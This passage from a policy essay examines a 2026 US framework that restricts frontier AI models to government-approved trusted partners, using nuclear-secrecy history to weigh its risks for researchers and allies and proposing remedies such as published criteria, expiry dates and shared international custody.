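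*The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) gives a more encouraging example. Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary at the time of the Snowden leaks. The Obama administration responded by declassifying a large amount of material, appointing independent experts to review the programmes, and adding safeguards for foreign intelligence surveillance. No developer faces comparable pressure to disclose its records. But these reforms came only after an illegal leak, so they are weak evidence that ordinary oversight would have been enough. States have better means of correction than companies, but they tend to use them late when the facts are secret.

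### Force, secrecy and the temptation to use what one learns

A state can punish those who refuse to cooperate. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during their dispute over military uses, and RUSI argues that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request. Reddy observes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used the voluntary system to shape the release of two leading models within weeks. OpenAI agreed to its limited release exactly two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, though it may have done so for its own reasons.

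States can also use what they learn. On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The government therefore wants to use these models, helps decide who else gets them early, and has a financial and military interest in the result. An agency that read a training method to judge its safety might see how to use it to build a better hacking model. Companies show METR their secrets partly because METR doesn't train models or attack foreign networks.

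Governments can use secrecy law to hide embarrassing information as well as dangerous information. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission memo told staff to keep secret any documents about experiments on people that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Americans learned of the memo in the 1990s. Governments can also use secrecy law against people outside government. In 1979 the US government won a court order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

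The Center for American Progress gives a more partisan hypothetical, in which the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but refuses the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But with an unpublished list and no stated criteria, the public couldn't rule it out.

The government's control has also had limits. The government cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks, and Axios reports that the framework does not restrict open models after their release, so anyone can still study them without permission. A researcher who wants to know how a closed company's training method works has no such alternative, so a government veto would harm her more than it harms an ordinary customer.

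### What allies and foreign scientists lose

The June directive made no distinction between a British safety researcher and a Chinese spy. When Axios asked about the White House's AI framework, the European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Conner says the framework might even prevent developers from sharing models with other governments.

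Froman compares American control over frontier models to China's control over magnets, whose supply China can cut off whenever it likes. Other countries have to choose between building on American models that they could lose overnight and using weaker ones, many of them Chinese. Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own. Most of these projects can't be a response to the directive, which was less than three weeks old when he wrote, but it gave their supporters a good argument. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the cutoff "another wake-up call".

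Britain's nuclear history suggests how an ally might react. British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, and their government expected the partnership to continue. The 1946 Act ended most of it. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. The United States didn't resume full cooperation until 1958, so it went twelve years without Britain's full help, and the restriction still didn't prevent Britain from getting the bomb. It also didn't stop the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the wartime project and tested a bomb in 1949.

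An ally cut off from frontier AI might find it harder to catch up, because training a leading model takes enormous computing power as well as knowledge. Its dependence on foreign models is therefore more likely to last. This dependence is particularly bad for safety research, because a country can use a foreign model for years without anyone it trusts having seen how the developer trained it.

### Remedies

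Publishing the criteria would be the easiest improvement. The government has a good reason to classify its hacking tests, since a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for becoming a trusted partner. RUSI proposes that governments and companies agree now to publish what triggers a review and what a trusted designation requires, and leave formal standards for later. The Atomic Energy Commission published its rules for access permits during the Cold War, so a government can publish how it admits people to a programme while keeping the programme's content secret.

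Criteria are useful when applicants can prove they meet them. For example, the government could admit any electricity company that serves more than 100,000 people and has passed a security audit in the past year. If it refused a company that qualified, the company could appeal, using its audit certificate as evidence. Researchers need a similar rule and a judge who is allowed to read the secret evidence against them. Published criteria would help applicants much less without an appeal, because officials could ignore them.

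Restrictions should also expire. The order limits the government's preview to 30 days, but sets no limit on how long a model may then be available only to trusted partners. A directive like the one in June could lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it and gave written reasons. The Center for American Progress likewise wants any power to restrict models to be temporary, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

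An expiry date can end the duty to keep a method secret, though officials will still know the method. Restricted Data has no automatic expiry, so atomic secrets stay closed until somebody decides to release them. One year would be a better starting point for most training methods, since they lose value much faster than bomb designs. The agreement should also forbid officials from using the method for anything except the assessment. That rule is hard to enforce inside a secret agency, which is a reason to show the method to a few scientists outside the agencies that would benefit from it.

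Legislators can oversee work that is kept secret from the public. The 1946 Act set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", which gave it access to secrets that few committees have had. But its members became strong supporters of nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress broke up the Commission, partly because the Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. A committee for AI would need members who rotate, and its closed briefings should be accompanied by published figures on how many partners the government approved and refused, how many were foreign, and how long each restriction lasted.

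Adding vetting bodies helps only if they can disagree, since the earlier calculation showed that two bodies that always agree are no better than one. Executive Order 14409 involves the Treasury, the Pentagon, Homeland Security and several advisers, but all of them answer to the president. At least one body should answer to someone else, such as an independent regulator. For safety research, a developer should also be free to admit an evaluator on its own authority, as Anthropic did with METR, unless the government can show a specific danger. The researcher in the opening example would then keep most of her 78% chance.

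Sharing custody among countries would do the most for allies, but it is the hardest remedy to arrange. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own the world's most dangerous atomic facilities. The plan collapsed within months, largely because the Soviet Union wouldn't accept inspections while the Americans still had bombs. A smaller group did better in 1970, when Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop gas centrifuges together and to require the consent of all three governments for major decisions. Their company, Urenco, still enriches uranium, but it also suffered one of the worst leaks in nuclear history when Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s.

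Countries that share AI know-how would have to decide what the sharing is for. If every government must consent before anyone sees a method, no single state can easily misuse it, but any of them can shut out the others' researchers. If each government can admit its own researchers, allies no longer depend on Washington, but more people learn the secret. At the leak rate assumed earlier, three countries that each admit ten people would have a 14% chance of a leak in a year, compared with 5% for one country. Letting each ally name two or three scientists to a joint team on the developer's premises would be enough for most safety questions. Each ally would then have someone it trusts who has read the records, and a leak would be less likely than if each country kept its own copy.
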